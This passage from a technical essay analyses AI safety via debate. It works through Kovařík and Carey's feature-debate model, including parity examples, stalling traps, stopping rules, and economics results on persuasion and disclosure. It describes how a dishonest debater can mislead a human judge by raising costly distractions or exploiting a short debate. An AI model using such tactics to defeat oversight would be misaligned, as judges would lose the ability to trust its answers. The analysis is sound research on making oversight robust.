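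If λ is negative, extra rounds only hurt the true answer's chances. Sornwanee allows for this because some truths may have little evidence in their favour. When λ is negative and there are two possible answers and enough rounds to overcome the prior, both agents commit to the false answer at the start, even if they slightly prefer the human to be right. The model has no equivalent of a certificate, so no amount of time guarantees that the truth can win.

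### Parity: when any fact can overturn the rest

Suppose a lamp has K switches and is on when an odd number of them are up. If each switch is independently up with probability 1/2, a judge who knows the positions of K − 1 switches still knows nothing about whether the lamp is on, because the last switch is equally likely to leave it on or off.

The judge therefore stays at 1/2 unless the debaters reveal every switch, and one of them always prefers to prevent that. With K = 3 and N = 2, there are four arguments and only three switches to show, but the debater on the false side can show fillers, and the other has time for only two switches. The only optimal answer is 1/2, so the error is 1/2 in every world, which gives the average in Proposition 10. The true answer wins only if N is at least K. Certificates don't help, because every certificate for parity contains all K features. Parity questions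 are the only ones here for which Proposition 9 can't be improved.

The judge can also be confidently wrong. Keep three switches, but let each be up with probability only 0.01, and suppose that all three are up. The lamp is then on, so the true answer is 1. The judge's belief that it is on depends on how many switches the debaters have shown:

| Switches shown, all of them up | Judge's belief that the lamp is on |
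| --- | --- |
| None | 0.029 |
| One | 0.980 |
| Two | 0.010 |
| Three | 1 |

The judge always expects the remaining switches to be down, so each one that turns out to be up reverses a nearly certain view.

With N = 1, the last speaker decides which view the judge ends with. If High speaks last, High wants exactly one switch revealed, so High reveals a switch if Low opened with a filler and a filler if Low opened with a switch. This gives H = 0.980. If Low speaks last, Low wants zero or two switches revealed, so Low matches High's opening. Two fillers leave the judge at 0.029, and two switches leave the judge at 0.010. High does better by opening with a filler, so L = 0.029.

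Every answer between 0.029 and 0.980 is optimal, and the error can be as large as 0.97. Lengthening the debate to N = 2 doesn't help. The last speaker can still choose, and the optimal answers run from 0.010 to 0.980. The honest debater can't show all the switches until N = 3.

### Stalling: when a distraction costs more to answer than to raise

Some misleading arguments take longer to answer than to make. A debater can use them to use up the debate's time, so that the judge decides before hearing the case for the true answer. Kovařík and Carey show how to add such distractions to almost any question.

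In one example, the answer to a question is yes if two facts are both true, and each is true with probability 1/2. Both are in fact true. The judge initially gives yes a probability of 1/4, and the honest debater can prove the answer in two arguments.

We now add a trap that depends on two new features, x and y, each equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The trap function S(x, y) is 0 if x is exactly 1 and y isn't, and 1 in every other case. We multiply the original question by S, so x = 1 rules out a yes answer unless y = 1 too. The judge's prior assigns zero probability to x = 1, so the judge still starts at 1/4.

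Suppose, though, that x and y are both 1. The problem exists and so does the fix, so the true answer is still yes. If the dishonest debater reveals x, the judge's belief in yes drops to 0, because a fix seemed as impossible to the judge as the problem did. The honest debater then has to use an argument to reveal y just to return the debate to where it was.

Kovařík and Carey give two ways to make this worse. One can multiply in several traps, or one can require several fixes for the same problem. With d traps that need k fixes each, the honest debater has to make 2 + kd arguments, which is also the smallest N at which the truth wins:

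| Traps | Fixes needed per trap | Arguments to set off all the traps | Arguments the honest debater needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 14 |

If the opponent has the last word, one unanswered trap in the final argument is enough to bring the judge to 0. The honest debater therefore has to answer traps before the opponent uses them.

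If N is too small, the result depends on what the honest debater has to give up. With N = 2 and a single trap that needs one fix, the honest debater can show that fix and one of the two facts, which leaves the judge at 1/2. If the trap needs two fixes, the honest debater can't show either fact, and the judge ends at 1/4. If it needs three, the honest debater can't repair the damage at all, and the judge ends at 0 even though the answer is yes.

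### What reversing the order misses

The order-reversal test missed the error in the majority example. It also misses the error in three of the following four debates, in all of which the true answer is 1:

| Question | Judge starts at | L | H | Worst-case error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten fair parts, all working, N = 5 | 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.97 |
| Three fair switches, N = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
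| Three rarely-up switches, all up, N = 1 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.980 | 0.97 |
| Two facts and a trap with three fixes, N = 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Speaking order matters only in the debate about the lamp whose switches are rarely up, but its effect there is very large. When the debaters are assigned opposite sides, the one assigned to argue that the lamp is on gets −0.94 when speaking first and 0.96 when speaking second. Reversing the order changes nothing in the other three debates, even though the error is between 0.5 and 1.

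The test detects disputes in which a late argument can overturn an earlier one, but not a shortage of time that affects the judge equally in both orders. Detecting such a shortage requires a longer debate, and one extra round may not be enough. With three fair switches, the judge is still at 1/2 when N goes from 1 to 2, and reaches the truth only at N = 3.

### Rare worlds, wrong priors and doing no harm

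Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that these examples count against debate. Kovařík replied, and they disagreed partly about which worlds matter. Shah argued that in a very surprising world the judge should be surprised repeatedly. If one draws worlds from the prior, the judge will usually be surprised very little.

The lamp with rarely-up switches supports this. The judge's belief is unstable only if at least two of the three switches are up, which happens about 3 times in 10,000. In every other world, L and H are equal and only 0.02 from the truth. Even if the worst optimal answer always wins, the average error is about 0.02. Stalling has a similar limit. If the judge correctly believes that one fatal-looking problem in 100 has a fix, then giving up on a claim after hearing of such a problem is right 99 times out of 100, and the example describes the remaining case.

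Kovařík agreed that going wrong in a very unlikely world is not a defect, but pointed out that a judge with a wrong prior can face the same instability in typical worlds. Suppose the judge thinks each switch is up with probability 0.01 when the true probability is 1/2. At least two switches are then up in half of all worlds, and in each of these the optimal answers range from 0.03 or less to 0.98. Likewise, if half of all fatal-looking problems have a fix but the judge believes only one in 100 does, stalling becomes a good general strategy. Shah answered that any method of aligning AI must assume that the information people supply is correct to some extent. That is reasonable in general, but the guarantee here depends on the judge's estimates of rare events, which people often get wrong.

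In the lamp example with fair switches, the error is 1/2 in every world, so rarity doesn't explain it. Shah answered that this case does no harm, because the judge ends at the same 1/2 as before, and that debate can acceptably fail on some questions as long as it doesn't mislead the judge about them. Shah and Kovařík both wanted debaters to be able to say that a question is too hard to settle, and Kovařík shared Irving and colleagues' concern that saying so must not always win.

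Shah also objected to measuring the judge's final error at all, and proposed asking whether the debate makes the judge's beliefs more accurate. By this standard, the debate about the ten-part machine is a small success, because it moves the judge from 0.001 to 0.031 when the truth is 1. The debate about the lamp with rarely-up switches also does well on average over worlds. A judge who reported the prior would have an average error of 0.057, and the debate reduces this to 0.02 or less.

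But some of these debates leave the judge worse off even by Shah's standard. In the trap with three fixes, the judge's estimate falls from 1/4 to 0 when the answer is yes. When exactly two of the rarely-up switches are up, the lamp is off and the judge's estimate starts almost right at 0.029, but High can raise it to 0.98 by speaking last. Both worlds are rare under a correct prior, so the objection about harm depends on the objection about rarity.

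Kovařík measured the final error because he had in mind someone who starts with an opinion but trusts it too little to act on it. The debate then convinces this person completely, and they act on the result. They need the final answer to be right, and a small improvement over a belief they would never have used is worth little to them. He accepted that Shah's measure could suit other uses better.

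The choice between worst-case and average guarantees also depends on the purpose. Li and colleagues note that an average guarantee is enough for training debaters to be honest on most questions, but gives less assurance to someone who needs the answer to one unusual question.

Shah mainly criticized the rules of feature debate, since all the specific examples become manageable if debaters can challenge each other's claims. Kovařík agreed and said the examples were meant to illustrate general problems in a simple model, but he still expected similar problems under other rules. Any kind of debate will probably limit how long a chain of reasoning a debater can explain to a given judge, and a true claim that needs a longer chain will lose.

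## Arguments that add up, and when the judge can stop

On a parity question, one more fact can reverse what the judge believes. Kovařík and Carey also study the opposite kind of question, where the weight of each fact doesn't depend on what else the judge has heard. They have in mind decisions people make by weighing pros and cons. They think treating facts this way is often a reasonable approximation, as when choosing a car, and an especially good one for questionnaire results from unrelated people. These debates are easy to solve, and they show what a judge can and can't gain by stopping early.

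### Log-odds

The odds of a claim with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, 1 means 73%, 2 means 88%, 3 means 95% and 7 means 99.9%. Negative values mirror these, so −2 means 12%.

By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a used car is sound. Sound cars pass a routine check 99.5% of the time and faulty ones 90% of the time, so a pass adds ln(99.5/90), or about 0.1, to the log-odds that the car is sound. A warning sign that appears in 11% of sound cars and 30% of faulty ones subtracts about 1.0.

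These amounts add up if the facts are independent once we know whether the car is sound. If two checks both depend on the battery, the second pass would partly repeat the first, and a judge who added both amounts would count some of the evidence twice.

In Kovařík and Carey's version, the hidden fact X is 1 or 0, and the debaters can reveal features that are independent given X. The question is how likely X = 1 is given all the features, so the true answer f(w) is the probability a judge would reach after seeing them all. If a car passes every check and is still faulty, that doesn't count as a debate error.

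### Best play with independent evidence

Every feature is evidence for X = 1, evidence against it, or a filler worth 0. Each debater can make only N arguments, so High uses the N strongest features for X = 1 and Low uses the N strongest against it. A debater with fewer than N such features uses fillers for the rest. Debaters can't block an argument by making it first, because it moves the judge by the same amount whoever makes it.

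The judge's final log-odds are therefore the prior log-odds, plus the N strongest pieces of evidence for, minus the N strongest against. Speaking order doesn't affect this sum, so the two final beliefs L and H are equal and the last-mover advantage disappears. By the lemma on optimal answers, the judge's final belief is then the only optimal answer (Kovařík and Carey, Corollary 12).

That answer can still be far from the truth. The true log-odds include all the evidence and the judge's include only what the debaters had time to show, so

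true log-odds − judge's log-odds = (unused evidence for) − (unused evidence against).

The judge can miss a lot of evidence and still be exactly right if the two sides leave equal amounts unused. These sums make sense only if no single fact is infinitely strong and at most one side has an infinite total.

Now suppose the car has passed 100 routine checks, each worth 0.1, and shows three warning signs, each worth 1.0. The judge starts at even odds. All the evidence together comes to 10 − 3 = 7, so the true answer is 99.9%. I.e., High is on the true side and Low on the false side. The result depends on N as follows:

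| N | Judge's final log-odds | Judge's belief that the car is sound | Unused evidence for | Unused evidence against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.9 | 29% | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 3 | −2.7 | 6% | 9.7 | 0 |
| 10 | −2.0 | 12% | 9.0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 50% | 7.0 | 0 |
| 60 | 3.0 | 95% | 4.0 | 0 |
| 100 | 7.0 | 99.9% | 0 | 0 |

With N = 3, the only optimal answer is 6%, and a debater who honestly answers 99.9% loses 0.94 against an opponent who gives it. When N is below 30, any debate leaves the judge further from the truth than no debate. The two sides tie at N = 30, and the true side is ahead from N = 31. The order-reversal test detects nothing at any debate length.

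Fillers account for much of the delay. If every feature were either a check or a warning sign, the false side would run out of warning signs after three rounds and then have to reveal passed checks itself. The judge's log-odds would rise by 0.2 per round instead of 0.1, and the true side would be ahead from N = 17.

A judge who stops after three rounds can't tell whether the belief of 6% is a mistake, because the debaters could make the same six arguments about another car for which 6% is right. Suppose this other car has the same 100 passes and three warning signs, but also 97 weaker faults worth 0.1 each. All its evidence adds up to 10 − 3 − 9.7 = −2.7, which gives a belief of 6%.

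### Three ways to stop

A fixed length is the simplest stopping rule, but it works in this example only if the designer chooses a long enough debate. A designer who doesn't know how much evidence exists might prefer to stop when the judge is confident enough.

Suppose the debate ends as soon as the log-odds reach 2 in either direction, which means 88% confidence. After two rounds the log-odds are −1.8. In the third round the last warning sign takes them below −2, and the false side wins. With a threshold of 3 instead, the debate continues past the early drop and the true side wins in round 60. But if there were a fourth warning sign, the false side would win in round 4 even with the higher threshold, although all the evidence together would still favour the car at 99.8%.

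Confidence thresholds work much better when nobody selects the evidence. If facts reach the judge in an order unrelated to what they show, a judge with a correct prior who stops at 88% confidence is right 88% of the time. Here the debaters put their best facts first, and one side has most of its evidence in small pieces, so the naive judge's 94% confidence that the car is faulty is a poor guide to how often such a judge would be right.

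Kovařík and Carey's rule lets the judge stop once the trailing side's remaining arguments can't move the judge's belief past the midpoint between the two answers, which is log-odds of 0 for answers of 0 and 1. The rule assumes that debaters reveal their strongest arguments first, so if the trailing side's latest argument was worth s and N − n rounds remain, its remaining arguments can add at most (N − n)s. The leader won't close the gap itself, because it can always play fillers.

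With N = 25, for example, the true side trails by 0.9 after the first round but could still add 2.4, so the debate continues. After the second round it trails by 1.8 and could add 2.3. After the third it trails by 2.7 and could add only 2.2, so the judge stops. With N = 100, the true side can still catch up after the third round, and the debate continues until round 31, when the true side takes the lead. The judge can stop then because the false side's latest argument was a filler, which means it has nothing left to add.

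| Stopping rule | Ends in round | Judge's belief then | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed length, N = 3 | 3 | 6% | False side |
| Fixed length, N = 100 | 100 | 99.9% | True side |
| Log-odds of 2 either way | 3 | about 6% | False side |
| Log-odds of 3 either way | 60 | 95% | True side |
| Safe rule, N = 25 | 3 | 6% | False side |
| Safe rule, N = 100 | 31 | 52% | True side |

The safe rule guarantees the same winner as the full-length debate and can save many rounds, such as 69 out of 100 in the last row. It doesn't guarantee that this winner is right, since a debate of 25 rounds gives the wrong winner even at full length. The judge's belief at the stopping point can also differ from where the full debate would have ended, which is 38% with N = 25 and 99.9% with N = 100. Someone who needs the probability as well as the winner therefore can't use the rule as it stands.

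The assumption that debaters lead with their strongest arguments is fairly safe if they care only about winning. If a debater holds back a strong argument, the rest of their case looks weaker than it is, and the judge may stop before hearing that argument.

To learn something about the truth, the judge has to know how much evidence remains unseen. Kovařík and Carey suppose that the question depends on at most K features and put the true log-odds within (K − 2N)s of the judge's, where s is the strength of the stronger of the two final arguments. The formula subtracts one relevant feature for every argument, so it fails when debaters play fillers, which use up none. In the car example, K is 103, N is 50 and s is 0.1, so the formula allows a gap of 0.3. But the judge is at 2 and the truth is 7, a gap of 5. The false side played 47 fillers, which left 50 relevant features unseen, and 50 × 0.1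 = 5. Since the false side has visibly run out of evidence, the judge can also conclude that the truth is no lower than 2.

### Stopping when the trailing side gives up

The last observation suggests a rule that doesn't fix the debate's length in advance. Only the trailing side speaks, and the debate ends when it has nothing left to add. If arguments carry no penalty, the side with more evidence always wins, because the loser has shown everything it has and is still behind, and any evidence the leader hasn't used would only widen the gap. In the car example, the true side needs 31 arguments and the false side three, and none of the 34 is filler. The judge may still end well short of 99.9%, but on the correct side of 50%.

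Arguments usually take effort to make, though, and here the true side has to make about ten to answer each of its opponent's. As with stalling, the side whose case takes longer to make may give up first.

Economists have studied contests that end in this way. Gul and Pesendorfer (2010), in *The War of Information*, model two parties who pay to supply information to a voter, who then picks one of them. The information flows continuously and ends when the parties quit. A party with a lower cost supplies more, and this discourages its opponent, which supplies less. (The abstract of the 2012 journal version, also called *The War of Information*, has both of these effects the wrong way round.)

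*Collective Sampling* (Zhou, 2023) restates the model so that one can calculate how often the voter chooses correctly. The voter initially puts the probability that Party 1 is the better party at 1/2, and chooses Party 1 if the final probability is above 1/2. The chosen party gets a prize of 1. Only the trailing party pays to continue, because the leader would gain nothing by going on. In the unique equilibrium, Party 1 quits when the voter's probability falls to a level g, and Party 2 quits when it rises to a level G.

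In this model, each party decides only whether the voter sees more of a noisy public signal, not what the signal shows. The voter's belief when the contest ends is therefore a calibrated probability, and the voter's accuracy follows from the two quitting points. Here a = 1/2 − g and b = G − 1/2.

1. The average of the voter's final belief must equal the starting belief of 1/2, since otherwise the voter could predict a change of mind and should have made it already. So the belief reaches G with probability a/(a + b) and g with probability b/(a + b).
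2. At G the voter chooses Party 1 and is right with probability 1/2 + b. At g the voter chooses Party 2 and is right with probability 1/2 + a.
3. Overall, the voter is right with probability 1/2 + 2ab/(a + b).

If one party gives up easily, the other can't make up for it. With a = 0.07, for instance, accuracy stays below 64% however stubborn Party 2 is. This is why Gul and Pesendorfer call the parties' actions complements from the voter's point of view.

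The table below shows how the quitting points depend on costs in a numerical solution of Zhou's version of the model. In each unit of time, new information moves the voter's log-odds towards the truth by 1 on average. Costs are shares of the prize per unit of time.

| Party 1's cost | Party 2's cost | Party 1 quits at | Party 2 quits at | Party 1 wins | Voter is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
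| 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 39% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 15% | 62% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 37% | 65% |

Party 1 is the better party half the time in every row, but in the fourth row it wins only 15% of contests because answering bad news costs it too much. Raising the low-cost party's cost from 0.22 to 1.25 gives the fifth row, where the voter is right slightly more often even though information costs more. The effect depends on the costs, since going from the third row to the second also raises the low-cost party's cost but makes the voter less accurate. Gul and Pesendorfer accordingly write only that raising the low-cost party's cost *may* be beneficial.

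In an earlier abstract for *The War of Information*, Gul and Pesendorfer apply the model to courts and conclude that the best burden of proof favours the advocate with the higher cost. Presumably, a lighter burden keeps that advocate from giving up too soon.

Other contests in which each side can surrender have similar equilibria. *Evolving Wars of Attrition* (Gieczewski, 2023) generalizes the model to fights whose costs change unpredictably, such as price wars and protests. Each side surrenders once conditions are bad enough. A lower cost makes a side more willing to fight on and its opponent less willing. In the limit, as conditions change more and more slowly, the side with the lower cost relative to the prize wins immediately. Stamina might similarly decide a debate made up of very weak arguments before much evidence is out.

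People behave roughly as these models predict. In *Information gatekeepers* (2011), Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey had laboratory subjects play two adversaries who could buy public evidence to influence a decision-maker. Subjects bought more when their own cost was low and when their adversary's was high. About 15% of their choices departed from the equilibrium. Overbuying was more common than underbuying, at rates of 39% and 8%, and subjects learned little over 40 rounds. Overbuying costs the parties money but gives the decision-maker more evidence.

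The outcome also depends on who can end the debate. If either side could end the car debate, whoever spoke first would reveal one fact, take the lead and stop. Zhou finds more generally that participants learn too little when any one of them can end the search for information, and may learn too much when all have to agree to stop.

A lone advocate does even worse when listening takes the judge time or effort. Suppose a judge will approve a plan if it is at least 1/2 likely to be good, and now puts that probability at 1/3. The advocate, who wants approval whatever the truth, will stop supplying information as soon as the judge reaches 1/2. The judge is then indifferent between approving and refusing, so the information was worth nothing to the judge, who would do better not to listen at all. An opponent changes this by having a reason to continue at 1/2. In Zhou's model, competing advocates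 can stop only when all of them agree, and adding advocates or making their interests more opposed leads to more information.

Debaters in Kovařík and Carey's model know more than these parties do, because they see the whole world from the start. Gul and Pesendorfer consider a contest in which one party has such private knowledge. Its decision to continue is then evidence, since a party that knew it was wrong would be more willing to quit. Once the voter's belief that the party is right falls to a certain level, this evidence offsets any further bad news, so the belief can't fall lower while the party continues. A naive judge would miss this signal and respond only to the facts.

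### One bit at a time

In the car debate, each argument fully revealed one feature. In Kovařík and Carey's other special case, a single argument can reveal only part of a feature, such as the city someone lives in but not the address. They write each feature as a binary fraction, and each argument reveals the next digit of one feature, which halves that feature's remaining range. If a feature is 0.75, which is 0.11 in binary, the first digit places it between 0.5 and 1 and the second between 0.75 and 1.

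They also assume that later features matter less. Moving feature 1 across its whole range changes the answer by at most C/2, feature 2 by at most C/4, and feature i by at most C/2ⁱ, where C is a constant (L in Kovařík and Carey). The question can then depend on infinitely many features, so there may be no finite certificate, but a short debate can still bring the judge close to the truth.

A debater who wants this can reveal the next digit of feature 1, then the next digits of features 1 and 2, then those of features 1, 2 and 3, and so on.

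1. After n of these blocks, the debater has made 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 arguments. Feature 1 has n digits showing, feature 2 has n − 1, and feature i has n + 1 − i.
2. The remaining range of feature i is therefore 1/2ⁿ⁺¹⁻ⁱ wide. Multiplied by its importance of C/2ⁱ, this leaves an uncertainty of C/2ⁿ⁺¹ about the answer, the same for each of the first n features. Together they contribute Cn/2ⁿ⁺¹.
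3. The features after the nth are still unknown. Their importances add up to C/2ⁿ, which is 2C/2ⁿ⁺¹.
4. All the worlds the judge still considers possible therefore have answers within C(n + 2)/2ⁿ⁺¹ of the true one. The judge's final belief is an average over those worlds, so it is within the same distance.

Anything the opponent reveals can only narrow the possibilities further. Either debater can follow this plan alone, so neither can push the judge's final belief further from the truth than the plan allows, whoever speaks first. By the lemma on optimal answers, the debate error after N = n(n + 1)/2 rounds is at most C(n + 2)/2ⁿ⁺¹.

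Kovařík and Carey's Proposition 13 states a neater bound, C/2 to the power ⌊√N⌋, where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. The last line of their proof contains a slip. It replaces 2n/2ⁿ⁺¹ with 1/2ⁿ, but 2n/2ⁿ⁺¹ equals n/2ⁿ, which is n times as large. The two bounds compare as follows, as multiples of C:

| n | Rounds N | Bound from the derivation | Bound in Proposition 13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
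| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.313 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.188 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.109 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 36 | 0.0195 | 0.0156 |
| 10 | 55 | 0.0059 | 0.0078 |

The stated bound is still correct for long debates, because the number of completed blocks grows like √(2N), which is faster than √N and eventually makes up for the missing factor. When a debate ends partway through a block, each extra argument after n full blocks lowers the derived bound by C/2ⁿ⁺². With these lengths included, the stated bound follows from the derived one for every N from 51 up. Below 51, it does not follow when N is 1–2, 4–7, 9–13, 16–20, 25–29, 36–39 or 49–50.

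At these lengths, both the proposition and its proof are wrong. Suppose the answer is C times the sum of the features, with feature i weighted by its importance, 1/2ⁱ. The judge considers each digit almost certain to be 0, independently of the rest, but they are all 1. With N = 1, the honest debater's best move is to reveal the first digit of feature 1, which raises the judge's estimate to about C/4. The opponent reveals a digit of a feature with negligible weight. The true answer is C, so the error is close to 0.75C, well above the stated 0.5C. At all other lengths, the same example gets arbitrarily close to the derived bound, so nobody can improve that bound without assuming more about the judge's prior.

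The error shrinks much more slowly when debaters reveal single digits instead of whole features. If each argument gave a feature's exact value, a debater could reveal the N most important features and leave an error of at most C/2ᴺ. After ten rounds that bound is about 0.001C, compared with 0.188C for single digits.

With this bound, unlike with the safe rule, the judge knows how far the truth can be from the current belief. If C = 1, a judge who can tolerate an error of 0.05 can stop after 25 rounds. The judge needs to know C and the order of importance beforehand, and has to assume that at least one debater reveals digits in the order above, but not that the debaters play their strongest arguments first. A better method is to add up the ranges that remain open at any point and stop when the total is small enough, which works whatever the debaters have done.

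The importance weights keep the surprises small. Kovařík and Carey chose weights that halve for convenience, and other known weights would give other bounds. If no feature is much less important than the others, C has to be huge. For the lamp with three switches, the third switch alone can change the answer from 0 to 1, so C/8 must be at least 1 and C at least 8. The derived bound then doesn't fall to 1/2 until N = 21, although three digits, one for each switch, settle the question completely.

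## How a judge with little time should read selected evidence

A strategic judge can do better than a naive one, because what a debater leaves out is also evidence. Economists have studied such judges since the 1980s. Some ask which rule for interpreting arguments gives the fewest wrong verdicts when a judge has time for only two.

### What a party doesn't show

Sceptical inference means assuming the worst about anything a party could have shown but didn't. Suppose restaurants have hygiene grades from 1 to 5, all equally common, and may choose whether to display them. If none do, diners expect the average, 3. Restaurants with a 4 or 5 then gain by displaying their grades, so a missing grade now means 1, 2 or 3, which is 2 on average. The 3s then gain by displaying theirs, which lowers the average of the rest to 1.5, so the 2s display theirs too. In the end diners know every grade. *Evidence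 in Games and Mechanisms*, a survey by Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025), shows that this is the only equilibrium outcome if every party can prove its grade and gains from any improvement in the judge's opinion.

A judge like this may not need a debate. Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that competition between parties may be unnecessary if the judge is strategically sophisticated, knows which facts matter and knows what the parties want. If the judge lacks this sophistication or knowledge, competition isn't generally enough to bring out the truth, but it can be when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, since each side then has a reason to reveal what the other would hide. These results assume that the parties can prove whatever is true and have time to do so.

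It also matters whether the judge knows that a party has something to show. Suppose inspectors have visited only half of the restaurants, picked at random. Restaurants graded 1 or 2 can hide among those that were never graded. The restaurants showing no grade average about 2.6, so only restaurants with a 3 or better display theirs. Real debaters can often claim, in the same way, that they have nothing to show, which debaters who know everything about the world cannot do.

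Limited time causes a different problem, because a party has to leave out some facts even if all of them are favourable. Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, studied a party that can prove only some of its information. In the version that Ben-Porath and colleagues present, a product's value is the number of its good attributes, and the seller has time to prove only one. Suppose there are five attributes, each good with probability 1/2. A naive buyer who sees any one good attribute estimates the value at 3. If the seller picks a good attribute at random, a strategic buyer learns only that there is at least one, and estimates about 2.6. But suppose the buyer expects to see the *first* good attribute on a list. Showing the fourth then reveals that the first three are bad. The buyer's estimate is 3 if the seller shows the first attribute and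 drops by 0.5 for each later one, so the seller does best to show the earliest good one. Both ways of playing are equilibria, but the buyer learns much more from one fact in the second. Fishman and Hagerty conclude that rules limiting a party's choice of what to disclose can make disclosures more informative.

### Five reports and two arguments

*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) applies this thinking to a debate. A judge chooses between two outcomes using five features, which the paper calls aspects. Each feature favours one side or the other with probability 1/2, independently of the rest, and the right outcome is the one most features favour.

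In one of their examples, two people disagree about which of two television channels is better. An expert has written a report for each weekday naming the better channel that day. Debater 1 argues for channel A and debater 2 for channel B. Both know all five reports, but the judge knows none. Debaters can't forge reports and can show only those that favour their own channel, and a debater with nothing to show loses.

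The judge can hear only two arguments in total. If the judge could hear three, it would be enough to ask debater 1 for three favourable reports. The judge announces a persuasion rule, which says who wins after each possible exchange of arguments, and the debaters play optimally under that rule. There are 32 possible weeks, all equally likely. A week in which the wrong channel wins is a mistake, and the best rule leads to the fewest mistakes.

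Glazer and Rubinstein don't say how many mistakes a naive judge would make, but we can work it out. In 30 of the 32 weeks, each debater has at least one favourable report. A judge who hears one from each side knows about two days, one favouring each channel, and nothing about the other three. The judge therefore gives each channel a 1/2 chance of being the better one, and tossing a coin leads to 15 mistakes on average. In the other two weeks, one debater has no favourable report and the judge chooses correctly. A judge who tossed a coin without listening would average 16 mistakes, so the debate prevents only one.

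Strategic reasoning alone doesn't help either. If the debaters choose at random among their favourable reports, a strategic judge also stays at 1/2, because the situation is the same for both channels. Each debater always presents one argument, so the judge can learn more only from *which* reports they show. The rule therefore has to treat the days differently.

Suppose only debater 1 speaks, and wins by showing any two favourable reports. The judge then makes ten mistakes, one for each possible week in which A is better on exactly two days. If the two reports must come from consecutive days, the judge makes five mistakes. A wrongly wins in four weeks and wrongly loses in one, when it is better on only Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

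The best rule splits the week into Monday to Wednesday and Thursday to Friday, and requires two reports from the same part. Any three days include two from the same part, so a channel with a majority always passes. The rule is wrong only in the four weeks when A has exactly two days and they form an accepted pair: Monday and Tuesday, Monday and Wednesday, Tuesday and Wednesday, or Thursday and Friday. Each accepted pair adds one mistake, but a judge who accepts fewer than four pairs rejects so many real majorities that the total number of mistakes rises.

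If the debaters speak at the same time, each shows one report without knowing what the other will show. Under the best rule, the days form a circle, with Friday next to Monday, and debater 2 wins by showing a day next to debater 1's. If A has only Monday and Tuesday, debater 2 should answer Monday with Friday and Tuesday with Wednesday, but has to guess which one debater 1 will show, so each side wins half the time. This happens in ten of the 32 possible weeks. In five of them A has only two neighbouring days, and in the other five it has three days that aren't all in a row. The judge decides the remaining 22 weeks correctly, and so makes five mistakes on average across all 32.

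### The best table of counterarguments

The judge does even better if debater 2 speaks after hearing debater 1. Glazer and Rubinstein's best rule for this case is a table of replies. The right-hand column follows from the other two, because an opening wins if every reply that could defeat it is about a day that favours A.

| Debater 1 opens with | Debater 2 wins only by replying with | The opening wins if A has |
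| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | Tuesday | Monday, Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday | Tuesday, Wednesday, Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday | Wednesday, Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday | Tuesday, Thursday, Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday | Monday, Thursday, Friday |

We can check this by hand.

1. If A has one day or none, no opening wins, which is right.
2. If A has exactly two days, it should lose. It wins wrongly with Monday and Tuesday, by opening with Monday, and with Wednesday and Thursday, by opening with Wednesday. These two mistakes favour debater 1.
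3. If A has exactly three days, it should win, and there are ten such weeks. Opening with Monday wins the three that contain Monday and Tuesday. Opening with Wednesday wins the three that contain Wednesday and Thursday. The other three openings win one more week each. That leaves the week in which A has Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Debater 2 then answers Monday with Tuesday and either of the others with Thursday. This mistake favours debater 2.
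4. If A has four or five days, it always has a winning opening.

The total is three mistakes, and no other table does better. An opening that wins with a single day causes five mistakes by itself, so a better table could only use openings that need two or three days. An opening that wins with two days wins three of the ten three-day weeks but causes one mistake. An opening that needs three days wins one week and causes none. There are only five openings, so with no two-day openings, A wins at most five weeks, which leaves at least five mistakes. With one two-day opening, A wins at most seven weeks, and the three missed weeks plus the one mistake the opening causes make at least four. With two, A wins at most nine weeks, and the one missed week plus the two mistakes the openings cause make at least three. Three or more two-day openings already cause at least three mistakes.

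The best table isn't unique. If we delete Thursday from the last row, A wins the week with Monday, Wednesday and Friday, but it also wrongly wins the week with just Monday and Friday. There are still three mistakes, but they now all favour debater 1. A designer who considers one kind of error worse than the other could choose between the tables on that basis.

| Procedure | Mistakes in favour of A | Mistakes in favour of B | Total out of 32 |
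| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive judge, one argument each | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| One speaker, any two reports | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| One speaker, two consecutive days | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| One speaker, two from the same part of the week | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Best simultaneous debate | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Best sequential debate | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A debate in which both sides speak is thus not automatically better than hearing one side, and the simultaneous version is slightly worse. But sequential debate isn't always better than simultaneous debate. In the model in *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure* (Hu and Sobel, 2018), simultaneous disclosure allows all the information to be revealed and sequential disclosure generally doesn't, because informed parties who know what others have reported are harder to keep honest. Sequential debate can also favour whichever side is easier to explain. *Sequential versus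 simultaneous debates* (Blanchenay, 2010) summarises work by Levy and Razin in which two debaters compete for two slots of a judge's attention. One proposal takes one slot to explain and the other takes both. The simple proposal always wins if the debaters compete for one slot after the other, but only three times in four if they compete for both at once.

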